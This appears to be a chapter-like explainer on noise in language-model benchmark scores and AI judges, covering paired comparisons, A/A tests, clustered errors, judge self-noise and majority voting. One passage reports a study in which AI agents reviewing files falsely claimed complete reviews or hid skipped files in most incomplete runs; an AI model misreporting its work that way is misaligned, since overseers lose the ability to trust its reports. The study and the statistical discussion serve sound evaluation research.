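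Rare but serious failures are a harder problem. Suppose a criterion forbids recommending a lethal dose in medical answers, and 99.9% of strong responses and 99.5% of weak ones meet it. Its discrimination is only 0.004, and a sample of five strong and three weak responses would contain no failure about 98% of the time. Rubricon's −0.10 threshold would normally keep this criterion, but its other pruning rule might remove it, because an evasive answer that mentions no dose also passes. Roy and colleagues say their method is not meant for safety minimums and other rules that should override preferences.

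Some criteria rarely fail but catch dangerous errors. Developers can keep these when pruning a rubric and treat them like regression tests, checking them with planted violations and reporting any failure separately. The separate report matters because an answer that recommends a lethal dose could fail only one of 27 equally weighted criteria and still score 96%.

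## Sampling noise: how far a score moves on a second run or a new set of questions

Even with a correct answer key and strict criteria, a score depends partly on chance. A language model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones, so it can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. The benchmark's makers could also have collected different questions that were just as suitable, and the model might have scored higher or lower on those.

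Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which is the variation in a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, which is the variation from drawing one set of questions instead of another.

### Splitting the variance

Let A be a model's score on a question x, and let ε stand for the random choices in its answer. The law of total variance splits the variance of A into two parts:

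Var[A] = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A])

E_ε[A] is the model's average score on a question over many attempts. The data variance, Var_x(E_ε[A]), measures how much these averages differ between questions. The prediction variance, E_x(Var_ε[A]), measures how much the score varies between attempts at the same question, averaged over all questions.

When answers are scored right or wrong, a model has some chance pᵢ of passing question i, and these chances average p across the questions. The data variance is the average of (pᵢ − p)², and the prediction variance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). They add up to p(1 − p), the variance used in the ordinary standard error. The ordinary formula covers both kinds of noise but doesn't show how much comes from each.

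The table shows three invented models that each average 50% on a test of 100 questions.

| Model | Chance of a right answer | Prediction noise | Data noise | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100% on half the questions, 0% on the rest | 0 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Mixed | 90% on half the questions, 10% on the rest | 3 points | 4 points | 5 points |
| Guesser | 50% on every question | 5 points | 0 points | 5 points |

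It is the variances that add up, so the standard errors combine through their squares. For the mixed model, 3² + 4² = 5².

### What repeated runs reveal

The fixed model scores 50% every time a tester runs it on the same 100 questions, but on another 100 it might happen to know 45 or 55 of the answers. Repeated runs on the same questions can reveal prediction noise but not data noise, so identical scores don't show that the result is precise.

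Averaging over K runs divides the prediction variance P by K and leaves the data variance D as it was:

SE = √((D + P/K) / n)

Averaging nine runs of the mixed model reduces its prediction noise from 3 points to 1, but the total standard error only falls from 5 points to 4.1. No number of runs would bring it below 4 points.

Wang criticises the confidence intervals published for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, because they reflect only the variation between runs. Those intervals would be right if only the tasks in the set mattered, as with a driving theory test with a published list of questions or a list of famous open problems. But most benchmarks are meant to represent a much wider range of work.

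Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, also makes repeated runs agree more closely, but it doesn't necessarily make a comparison between models more precise. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, Wang found that data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, but the total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

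The spread of a few total scores gives a poor estimate even of prediction noise. Wang simulated five runs of a 100-question test, with a coin flip deciding each answer, and estimated the prediction variance in two ways. An estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of one that measured the variation on each question and averaged the results. The first would therefore typically be wrong by about 70%, and the second by about 3%.

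### Paired comparison

Two models that take the same test face the same easy and hard questions. If the questions happen to be easy, both scores rise and the gap between them changes much less. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by using the difference between the models on each question:

Var[A − B] = Var[A] + Var[B] − 2 Cov[A, B]

The covariance, Cov[A, B], is large when the models tend to pass and fail the same questions. An unpaired comparison leaves this term out, as if the models had answered different questions.

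With right-or-wrong scoring and one run per model, only the questions on which the models differ matter. If model A alone passes W_A questions and model B alone passes W_B, the gap in standard errors is approximately

z = (W_A − W_B) / √(W_A + W_B)

Suppose that A passes 400 of 500 questions and B passes 385. An unpaired comparison puts the three-point gap at 1.2 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. If A alone passes 30 questions and B alone passes 15, a paired comparison puts the gap at 15/√45, or 2.2 standard errors, which is significant. If those numbers are 65 and 50, the gap is only 1.4 standard errors. The total scores are the same in both cases, which is a good reason for leaderboards to publish the result on every question, as Wang recommends.

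Wang uses HumanEval, which has 164 questions, as an example. A model that scores 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. The unpaired standard error of the gap between two such models is √2 times as large, or about 5.5 points, so the gap must exceed about 11 points (1.96 standard errors) to be significant at the 5% level. The table shows how pairing and averaging over many runs reduce that threshold for typical pairs of models.

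| Method | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used unpaired confidence intervals of about seven points on either side of each score. With that method, two models' scores have to differ by about ten points to be distinguishable from sampling noise, and many of the scores in the report are closer than that.

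As a rule of thumb, readers who have only the total scores can use the ordinary standard error of one model's score to estimate the paired standard error of the gap between two models. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two are usually close. On SWE-bench Verified, two models near 80% would have to differ by about 3.5 points for the gap to stand out from sampling noise.

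A simple theory predicts this. Suppose both models have the same chance u of passing a given question, and u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution across questions, which puts most questions near 0% or 100%. The average of u(1 − u) is then p(1 − p)/2, so the two models' prediction variances add up to p(1 − p). The rule works less well on multiple-choice tests when models do little better than guess, because their results are then almost independent. All of Wang's data comes from tests that check whether an answer is correct, so the rule may not apply to scores from an AI judge.

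### More runs or more questions

In paired comparisons, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. On MATH-500, the data standard error was typically less than half the prediction standard error. Wang attributes this to similar training data and methods, which make the same questions hard for different models. Subtracting one score from the other cancels most of that shared difficulty, but not the models' random mistakes.

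Extra runs can make a comparison much more precise. If the prediction standard error is twice the data standard error, four runs per model reduce the total standard error by 37%, and 16 runs reduce it by half. The reduction can't exceed 55%, however many runs are added.

Averaging helps more when the models are nearly the same, as when a developer compares two ways of training from one starting point. In one such comparison on SWE-bench Verified, Wang found that data noise was only about a sixth of prediction noise, so with 36 answers averaged per question, a developer could detect effects about a quarter the size of those detectable with one answer. Averaging over just five consecutive saved versions of each model raised the gap between the two models from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

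New questions reduce noise more than extra runs do. A tester who can collect 2,000 answers from a model could ask 500 questions four times each or 2,000 questions once. The prediction noise is the same either way, but the data noise is half as large with 2,000 questions. Extra runs make more sense when good questions are scarce, which is common because experts have to write and check them.

Averaging also measures only one kind of ability. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of solving any problem in a set, while model B always solves half of them and never solves the rest. Model A averages 10% and model B averages 50%. But if a proof checker can pick out the correct attempts, model A will eventually solve every problem, while model B will still solve only half. With enough runs, even a gap of a tenth of a point becomes statistically significant, so testers also need to decide how large a gap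 would matter.

### The A/A test

A tester can check all of this by entering the same model twice under two names. Website developers call this an A/A test, after the A/B tests that compare two versions of a page. The true difference is zero, so any gap between the two scores is noise.

Both entries have the same chance of passing each question, so the data variance of the gap is zero. Wang gives the variance that remains as twice the prediction variance, which makes the standard error of the false gap

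SE = √(2P / n)

Suppose a model takes a 500-item test and passes 300 items 95% of the time, 100 items half the time, and 100 items 5% of the time. Its average score is 68% and its prediction variance is 0.088, so the gap between two runs of the same model has a standard error of 1.9 points. About one in 20 of these same-model comparisons (A/A tests) would show a gap of more than 3.7 points.

The two entries would disagree on about 88 items. If one passed 51 of those and the other passed the remaining 37, their scores might be 69.8% and 67.0%, which would look like a clear lead on a leaderboard. The paired formula puts the gap at 14/√88, or 1.5 standard errors, which is correctly below the threshold.

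Repeating the A/A test many times also checks the statistical method. With a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, about 5% of the tests should produce a "significant" gap. With an unpaired formula, only about 0.2% would do so in this example, so the formula would also miss many real differences. A rate well above 5% would mean the formula omits a source of noise.

Wang similarly compared models that differed only in their random training seed. On the Natural Questions benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than chance would predict, so the seed had a real effect on the models. Fewer pairs differed significantly on HellaSwag.

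An A/A test, which compares a model with itself, doesn't measure data noise, because both runs answer the same questions. If an AI judge does the grading, the gap between the two runs also includes any inconsistency in how the judge grades the same answer. Measuring that inconsistency requires a separate test.

### TASTE, a test with 92 items

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge AI safety research. Each item shows a model two research proposals, and the model has to pick the one an experienced researcher rated higher. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. The estimate for human experts is 77%.

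A model that guessed would average 50%, with a standard error of √(0.25/92), or 5.2 points. Fable 5's score is equivalent to about 55 correct pairs, which is 1.9 standard errors above chance. Baig and colleagues call this narrowly above chance, but it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The 60% score is also the best of 19 results. If 19 models all guessed independently, there would be about a 52% chance that at least one would get 55 or more pairs right. The 19 published scores range from 41% to 60%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly what guessing would produce. The models may still have a modest ability to judge proposals, which a test this small could easily miss.

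Baig and colleagues give intervals of roughly ten points on either side of each model's score and warn that this makes the models difficult to compare. Their finding that Fable 5 improves from 48% to 60% when it reasons for longer is also less certain than it looks. The difference is about 11 of the 92 pairs, which by the paired formula is significant only if the two settings gave different verdicts on at most 31 pairs. A similar rise appeared when the model scored one proposal at a time, but that experiment used the same pairs, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would hold on new ones.

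Fable 5 does 17 points worse than the experts, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors after allowing for the uncertainty in both figures. That calculation assumes the 92 pairs are independent, which they aren't, so the evidence that Fable 5 does worse may be weaker than it first seems.

### Related items

The 92 pairs in TASTE come from only 50 proposals, and four of these account for 40 of the pairs, ten each. If a model happens to rate one of these four as the researchers did, it may gain credit on most of that proposal's ten pairs.

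Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56% on the full test, but only 40% on the 52 pairs that don't involve the four proposals. On those 52 pairs, Fable 5 scored 62% and the estimate for human experts fell to about 70%, a gap of less than one standard error. One researcher also supplied the official answers for 38 of the 92 pairs, so the results depend heavily on that person's taste.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for tests with related items. These take into account how far scores within a group rise and fall together. If every group has m items and the correlation between scores in a group is ρ, then

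clustered SE = SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a reading test has 500 questions, five on each of 100 passages, and a model scores 80%. The ordinary standard error is 1.8 points. If scores on questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.5, the clustered standard error is √3 times as large, or 3.1 points. With a correlation of 1, the 500 questions would give no more information than 100 independent ones.

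This formula doesn't fit TASTE directly, because each pair belongs to two groups, one for each proposal. Wang's measurements also leave out the clustered correction, so the rule of thumb for the gap between two models may be too optimistic for tests with many related items.

### Noise from the set-up

The computers and software that run a test can also change its result. In agentic coding tests, models run programs in an isolated environment with limits on memory and time. If the hidden tests need more memory than the environment allows, the item fails even if the patch is correct. Under a strict time limit, a slow model can fail an item it would have solved with more time.

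A limit that is always too tight lowers the score on every run, so repeated runs will not expose it. A better test is a paired comparison of the same model under two limits. If 21 items pass only under the generous limit and 6 pass only under the strict one, the gap on a 500-item test is three points, or 2.9 standard errors, and is probably due to the limit rather than chance.

Temporary faults can affect many items in a single run. Wang's question-by-question noise estimate assumes that random variation is independent across questions, so it will be too small if a slow server makes dozens of items time out together. Running an A/A test at different times or on different machines can reveal such faults.

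In a small test, one fault can move a score by several percentage points. The UK's AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests and GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Its success rate is 92% if the interrupted test counts as a failure and 100% if it doesn't. Either way, the results are not good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra.

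The wording of the instructions also affects scores. Baig and colleagues mainly asked models to predict a particular researcher's rating, and Claude Opus 5 scored 51%. When they asked for the model's own opinion instead, Opus 5 scored 62%, above Fable 5's 60%. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so the team averaged over both orders.

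Sometimes a developer corrects the set-up after publishing the results. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for its Astra model. Within a few hours, the model's reported hallucination rate (how often it made things up) fell from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of performance. The gap between the models barely changed, from 8.0 points to 7.4, but the older model's rate rose from about three times the newer one's to almost five times.

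### Very small tests and extreme scores

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 assumes a normal distribution, which Wang considers a reasonable approximation for more than about 100 questions. With 92 pairs and a score near 50%, the approximation is only slightly off. It gives a 6% chance that random guessing would produce a score at least as far from 50% as Fable 5's, while an exact calculation gives about 8%.

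The approximation is much worse for 11 successes in 12 tests, where it gives an interval from 76% to 107%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that stays within the possible range, runs from 65% to 99%. For 12 successes in 12, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%. All 12 tests also used the same simulated network, so they don't measure how often the model would succeed on other networks.

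A small test can provide useful evidence if the effect is large. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra completed every test and GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. If both models took 12 tests and were equally able, the chance of a split that extreme would be less than one in a million.

As Wang points out, nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, because the model would have almost no chance of doing so by luck. But one success wouldn't show how often the model can solve such problems, or whether it is better at them than another model that has also solved one.

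## Self-noise: whether a judge repeats its own verdict

An AI judge can grade the same answer differently the second time. This adds noise to a score, on top of the variation in the model's answers and the chance involved in which questions are in the benchmark.

A judge's self-noise is the difference between two grades it gives the same saved response. The response hasn't changed, so any difference must come from the judge. Engineers often measure an instrument's noise in a similar way. For example, if a microphone records a faint hiss in a silent room, the hiss must come from the microphone itself.

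Self-noise is also different from disagreement between judges. Two judges can each repeat their own verdicts perfectly and still disagree on every item.

### Measuring self-noise

To measure self-noise, a tester saves the responses, sends the judge the same input R times and compares the verdicts. The tester must also check that the provider isn't returning a stored copy of the first verdict, which would make the judge look perfectly consistent.

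The flip rate of an item is the share of pairs of gradings in which the verdict differs. If a of the R verdicts are passes and the rest are failures, then

flip rate = a(R − a) / (R(R − 1)/2)

Ten gradings of an item make 45 pairs. A nine-to-one split gives a flip rate of 9/45, or 20%, and an even split gives 25/45, or 56%. The judge's flip rate is the average over all items, including those on which it never changes its verdict.

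A second measure is the unstable share, the share of items that receive more than one verdict. Suppose a judge grades 100 responses ten times each. It gives the same verdict every time on 90, splits nine to one on six and splits evenly on four. The unstable share is 10%, and the flip rate is (6 × 20% + 4 × 56%)/100, or 3.4%. A second grading would therefore change about three of the 100 verdicts, although the judge is inconsistent on ten responses.

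The unstable share grows with the number of gradings, R. If a judge has a 5% chance of giving the less common verdict on an item, its verdicts will differ about 10% of the time with two gradings and about 40% of the time with ten. Unstable shares are therefore comparable only between tests with the same R. The expected flip rate does not depend on R, and even one extra grading gives a fair estimate of it. If 5% of 500 verdicts change on regrading, the margin of error is about two percentage points.

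Self-noise is also a useful baseline for other experiments. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a medical benchmark, tested how much its rewritten criteria changed the grades of identical responses. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, but also on 7.3% of the criteria whose wording stayed the same, so the rewriting probably caused only part of the 17.7%. The 7.3% baseline may be too low, because criteria that needed no rewriting may also be easier to grade consistently.

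### Why temperature zero is not enough

A judge writes its verdict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At a temperature of zero, it should always choose the most likely token, so the same input should produce the same verdict. Many evaluators rely on this. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a mental health benchmark, lowered its judges' temperature from the default of 0.5 to zero to make their verdicts "deterministic" and reproducible.

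Lowering the temperature makes a judge's scores more consistent. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the repeated scores was 0.07 at a temperature of zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average scores ranked the responses about equally well at all three temperatures, but this was a fairly easy test because averaging five scores removes much of the noise and the responses came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy.

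Some variation remains at temperature zero, and one likely reason is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but a language model performs billions of these operations, so small differences can add up.

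Providers process requests from many customers in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the model adds numbers, which can slightly change the results because of rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the judge writes. Everything it writes afterwards, including the verdict, may then differ.

Two other mechanisms could have the same effect. Many large models send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, and the choice can depend on which other requests are in the batch. Providers also spread requests across different hardware versions.

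It is well established that rounding depends on the order of addition and that hosted models can vary at temperature zero. The claim that these mechanisms change judges' verdicts is still a hypothesis, because outside researchers can't see how a provider processed each request. In *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, Messina and Scotta propose measuring the effect without knowing its cause. Their "background temperature" is the temperature at which an ideal system would vary as much as the real one does when set to zero.

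Software that makes results independent of the batch can remove this source of variation. But most teams use a model through a provider's service and can't make this change, according to the engineering blog post *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (tianpan.co, 2026).

An evaluator may also forget to set the temperature. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, the open-source software that Japan's AI Safety Institute provides for safety evaluations. Because aisev called its judge without specifying a temperature, the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 runs, the verdicts on items near the pass mark disagreed up to about 50% of the time.

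Setting the temperature to zero reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. One or two of seven borderline items still changed between pass and fail, even when Tamba allowed the judge to consider only the most likely token. Because these items were borderline, they don't show how often verdicts change in general. Tamba also notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer offer a temperature setting, so evaluators who use them as judges can't try this remedy.

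### Half a million repeated gradings

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured self-noise on three benchmarks that use AI judges. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compares a model's response with one from an older GPT-4 model and picks a winner or declares a tie. On MT-Bench (80 two-part prompts), the judge scores each response from 1 to 10.

Ten models answered every prompt once, and Ayyagari saved the responses. Four judges then each graded every response ten times at temperature zero, with no change in model version. The exception was one judge that did not grade AlpacaEval because its run ended early. The study collected about half a million gradings.

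The MT-Bench column below shows how often the lead between two models on a single item changed from one grading to the next. It covers only the first part of each prompt.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Lead changes, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (main judge) | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
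| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

The main judge changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On those comparisons alone, its flip rate was 39.6%. This rate is high partly because it leaves out the comparisons on which the verdict never changed. With ten gradings, one dissenting verdict gives a flip rate of 20%, the minimum for any comparison in this group. Only 26% of the group had a single dissenting verdict, so most were close calls for the judge.

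The flip rate on unstable items was similar for every judge, from 34% to 40%. The judges differed mainly in how many items were unstable, which produced a 40-fold spread in their overall flip rates.

Part of that spread may come from the experiment's setup. Ayyagari did not turn off the provider's storage of repeated answers, so the true flip rates may be higher, and Haiku 4.5 may have looked steadier than it is. All four judges also ran on Google's cloud service, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with the smallest reasoning budget it allows.

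The flip rate also depends on what the judge is comparing. In a pilot study, Haiku 4.5 compared responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite on 80 Arena-Hard prompts. Its flip rate was 2.9%, more than 20 times its rate in the main study. The two models may have been more evenly matched than most pairs in the main study, and the main study also required verdicts in a fixed format. A flip rate measured on one benchmark therefore doesn't reliably predict the same judge's flip rate on another.

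The main judge's rankings were much more stable than its individual verdicts. On both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the same model came first and the same models made up the top three and top five in all ten runs. No model switched between beating the GPT-4 baseline and losing to it.

The noisier judges' rankings changed more between runs. On Arena-Hard, the set of models in Sonnet 4.5's top three differed between two runs at least 51% of the time, and the set in Sonnet 4.6's top five differed 53% of the time. But each judge ranked the same model first in every run.

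### Why most rankings survive

If a judge has a chance p of passing a response, two gradings differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The variance of a single grading is p(1 − p), which is half the flip rate. A flip rate of 5% therefore gives a variance of 0.025 per item. Over 500 items, the standard error from self-noise is

√(0.025 / 500) = 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points

The ordinary standard error for a win rate of 50% on 500 prompts is √(0.25 / 500), or 2.2 points. It already includes self-noise, which makes up a tenth of the variance. Most of the rest comes from the choice of prompts. A judge that always repeated its verdicts would reduce the standard error only from 2.2 points to 2.1.

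Ayyagari's resampling of the data supports the same conclusion. The main judge's ranking of ten models on Arena-Hard has nine pairs of neighbours. Resampling only the prompts left six of those pairs too close to separate, and resampling only the gradings left three. Resampling both still left six, so self-noise mostly affected pairs that the choice of prompts had already made too close to separate.

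As with the noise from a slow server, averaging removes much less self-noise if many verdicts shift together. This could happen if a provider moved an entire run to different hardware.

### When self-noise decides the result

Self-noise can reverse the order of two models with very similar scores. On AlpacaEval, the main judge gave average win rates of 39.6% to Llama 4 Maverick and 39.3% to Llama 3.3 70B. With 805 prompts and a flip rate of 5.3%, the standard error from self-noise is about 0.6 points for each model and 0.8 points for the gap. A gap of 0.3 points should therefore reverse in about 36% of runs, and it reversed in four of the ten.

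Even a judge that rarely changes its verdicts can't reliably order two models that are almost tied. Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, but its top five differed in at least 36% of pairs of runs. The models in fifth and sixth place were so close that a few changed verdicts could swap them.

Scores near the ceiling make close gaps more common. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score on MT-Bench was 9.58 out of 10, with a spread of 0.04 points across models and runs. Each model has 160 scores, so raising five of them by one point raises its average by 0.03. Unclear items add to the problem. Ayyagari showed the judges the second part of each MT-Bench prompt without the first, so a request to revise "your previous answer" made little sense. The main judge's rate of lead changes rose from 5.4% on the first parts to 7.5% on the second.

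A result that depends on a single item gets no benefit from averaging. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) examines AI judges that decide whether players' moves in a wargame succeed. Changing the judge altered between one ruling in 20 and one in nine, depending on the method. According to the paper, a finding based on one graded item is "a conclusion about your grader", whereas one based on hundreds can survive changes to 10% of the rulings. The altered rulings reflect disagreement between judges as well as self-noise, but averaging affects both in the same way.

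Judge noise can also change pass/fail decisions. Suppose a company releases a model only if it passes every item in a safety test. When the judge repeatedly grades the same saved responses, all but five always pass, and each of those five passes 90% of the time. The model then passes the whole test 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. If the company can grade the full set up to three times and stop at the first pass, the chance rises to 93%. Evaluators should therefore decide how many gradings to run, and how to combine them, before they see the first result.

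### Why published results differ

Other studies report both steadier and much less steady judges. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. The paper calls this the flip rate, but two verdicts on the same pair disagree more often than that. If 13.6% of the verdicts are in the minority, two drawn at random differ about 23.5% of the time.

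Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each at a temperature of 0.6. On MT-Bench conversations, the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. In every other case, at least two of the three pairs of verdicts disagreed, which implies a flip rate of at least 26%.

The steadiest result after Haiku 4.5's comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that had to review large collections of files. In 774 runs, the agent had not opened every file. Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of these runs eight times, deciding whether the agent admitted this in its report, failed to mention it or falsely claimed a complete review. Its verdicts were unanimous on 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7%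 of the time.

The table puts the results on a common scale. Its ranges are estimates because the papers report the size of the majority but not the share of pairs that disagree.

| Study and judge | Temperature | Gradings per item | Unstable share | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | no setting | 8 | 8.9% | about 3–5% |
| Ayyagari, Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard | 0 | 10 | 12.5% | 4.9% |
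| Yagubyan, two small OpenAI models | 1 | 50 | 69% | about 14–25% |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier, Qwen 3 on MT-Bench | 0.6 | 3 | 38.7% | at least 26% |

The tasks explain part of the difference. Smyth and colleagues gave their judge a list of the files that the agent had and hadn't opened, so it only had to compare the agent's report with the list. Yagubyan chose pairs of good responses. When the judges scored each response separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If two responses are equally good, a judge that keeps changing its preference isn't necessarily making mistakes, though a consistent verdict of "tie" would be more useful.

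Temperature also affects how often a judge repeats its verdict. When Yagubyan lowered it to zero, the share of minority verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, much closer to Ayyagari's results. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% of the time at 1.

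Yagubyan's figures also include position bias. The order of the two responses varied at random between gradings, so a judge that favours whichever response comes first would seem to change its verdict. The averages are imprecise because they come from only 29 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for each judge runs from about 8% to about 20%.

Some judges repeat their own verdicts more consistently than others, but no simple rule predicts which. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test of whether summaries matched their source articles, Llama 3.1 had a self-agreement of 0.33 and the newer Qwen 3 had 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Ayyagari's study, however, the most consistent judge was Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, and Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent than the older Sonnet 4.5 on MT-Bench.

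Whether unstable verdicts affect a study's main finding depends on which categories they switch between. Smyth and colleagues report that 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, and repeated grading gave 81.1%. In 43 of the 69 runs with unstable verdicts, the verdict mostly switched between saying the agent had falsely claimed a complete review and saying it had just failed to mention the gap. Both count as misleading, so those switches did not change the total.

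### What repeated voting fixes

A common remedy is to grade each response several times and use the majority verdict. This works well when the judge usually gives the same verdict, but much less well on close calls.

| Chance of the more common verdict | Majority of 3 gradings gives it | Majority of 11 gradings gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 55% | 57% | 63% |

Yagubyan found that a single grading matched the majority of all 50 gradings 86.6% of the time. Raising this to 95% took 11 gradings on average. On the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 gradings to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough to reach 95%.

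A verdict can match the judge's own majority and still be wrong. Majority voting reduces random variation but reinforces consistent errors. If a judge is right only 40% of the time on an item, the majority of three gradings will be right only 35% of the time.

Taking the majority of several gradings can still improve accuracy overall. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test on summaries, a majority of three gradings agreed with human labels more often than a single grading did. Accuracy rose from 69.8% to 72.3% for a DeepSeek model and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3. The researchers also conclude that turning off random sampling harms accuracy, but their evidence is weak because the three judges lost 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is no more than the typical variation between single runs.

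For a benchmark score, averaging the gradings is usually better than taking a majority, because an average preserves the difference between a vote of six to five and one of 11 to none. But the benefit of repeated grading can be small. In the example with 500 prompts and a flip rate of 5%, averaging five gradings reduces the self-noise from 0.7 points to 0.3, but the total standard error falls only from 2.24 points to 2.14. Adding 9% more prompts would reduce the total standard error by the same amount, whereas grading everything five times makes the judging five times as expensive.

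Extra gradings are more useful on the items that decide a result. Yagubyan suggests grading comparisons five to ten times to find the borderline ones, then grading only those 20 to 50 times. A shorter first round would miss too many of them. If an item's more common verdict has an 80% chance on each grading, three gradings will all agree 52% of the time, and the item will look stable.

Regrading often costs little. Ayyagari's half a million gradings cost about $5,000, and a team that only wants to know its judge's flip rate can regrade a few hundred saved responses. For published leaderboards, Ayyagari recommends at least five gradings per item. Five gradings are enough for a good average but not for a firm verdict on one item, since an item that fails all five could still have up to about a 45% chance of passing each time it is graded.

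Ayyagari and Tamba both want evaluators to publish the judge's self-disagreement along with the scores. A minimum report would include:

- the judge's exact version, its instructions, its temperature and its reasoning budget, and whether stored answers were turned off;
- the number of items, the number of gradings of each, and how many verdicts were missing or unreadable (in Ayyagari's pilot, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were, until a fixed format almost eliminated the problem);
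- the flip rate with a confidence interval, and the unstable share;
- the total score from each complete round of grading;
- every verdict on any item that could decide a pass or a failure, with the rule for combining them.

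## Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

A judge that always answers "pass" has no self-noise, because a second grading never changes its verdict. It is also useless, since every model it grades scores 100%. Evaluators need low self-noise before they can trust a single verdict, but low self-noise doesn't make the verdict right.

Some real judges have a milder form of this problem. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers. Nine people also scored the answers, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another. Llama's scores correlated at only 0.28 with the people's average. They were also 23 points too high on average, and having Llama grade the answers more times would repeat that error.

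### Agreement beyond chance

People usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, but raw agreement can be misleading when most responses pass. If human labelers pass 80% of responses, a judge that passes every response agrees with them 80% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of responses on which the judge and the people agree. The other term, p_e, is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their usual pass rate but their verdicts were unrelated. Suppose they agree on 85% of responses and each pass 80%. By chance, both would pass 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both would fail 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the judge that always passes gets.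 Even with a kappa of 0.53, the judge in this example passes more than a third of the responses that people fail.

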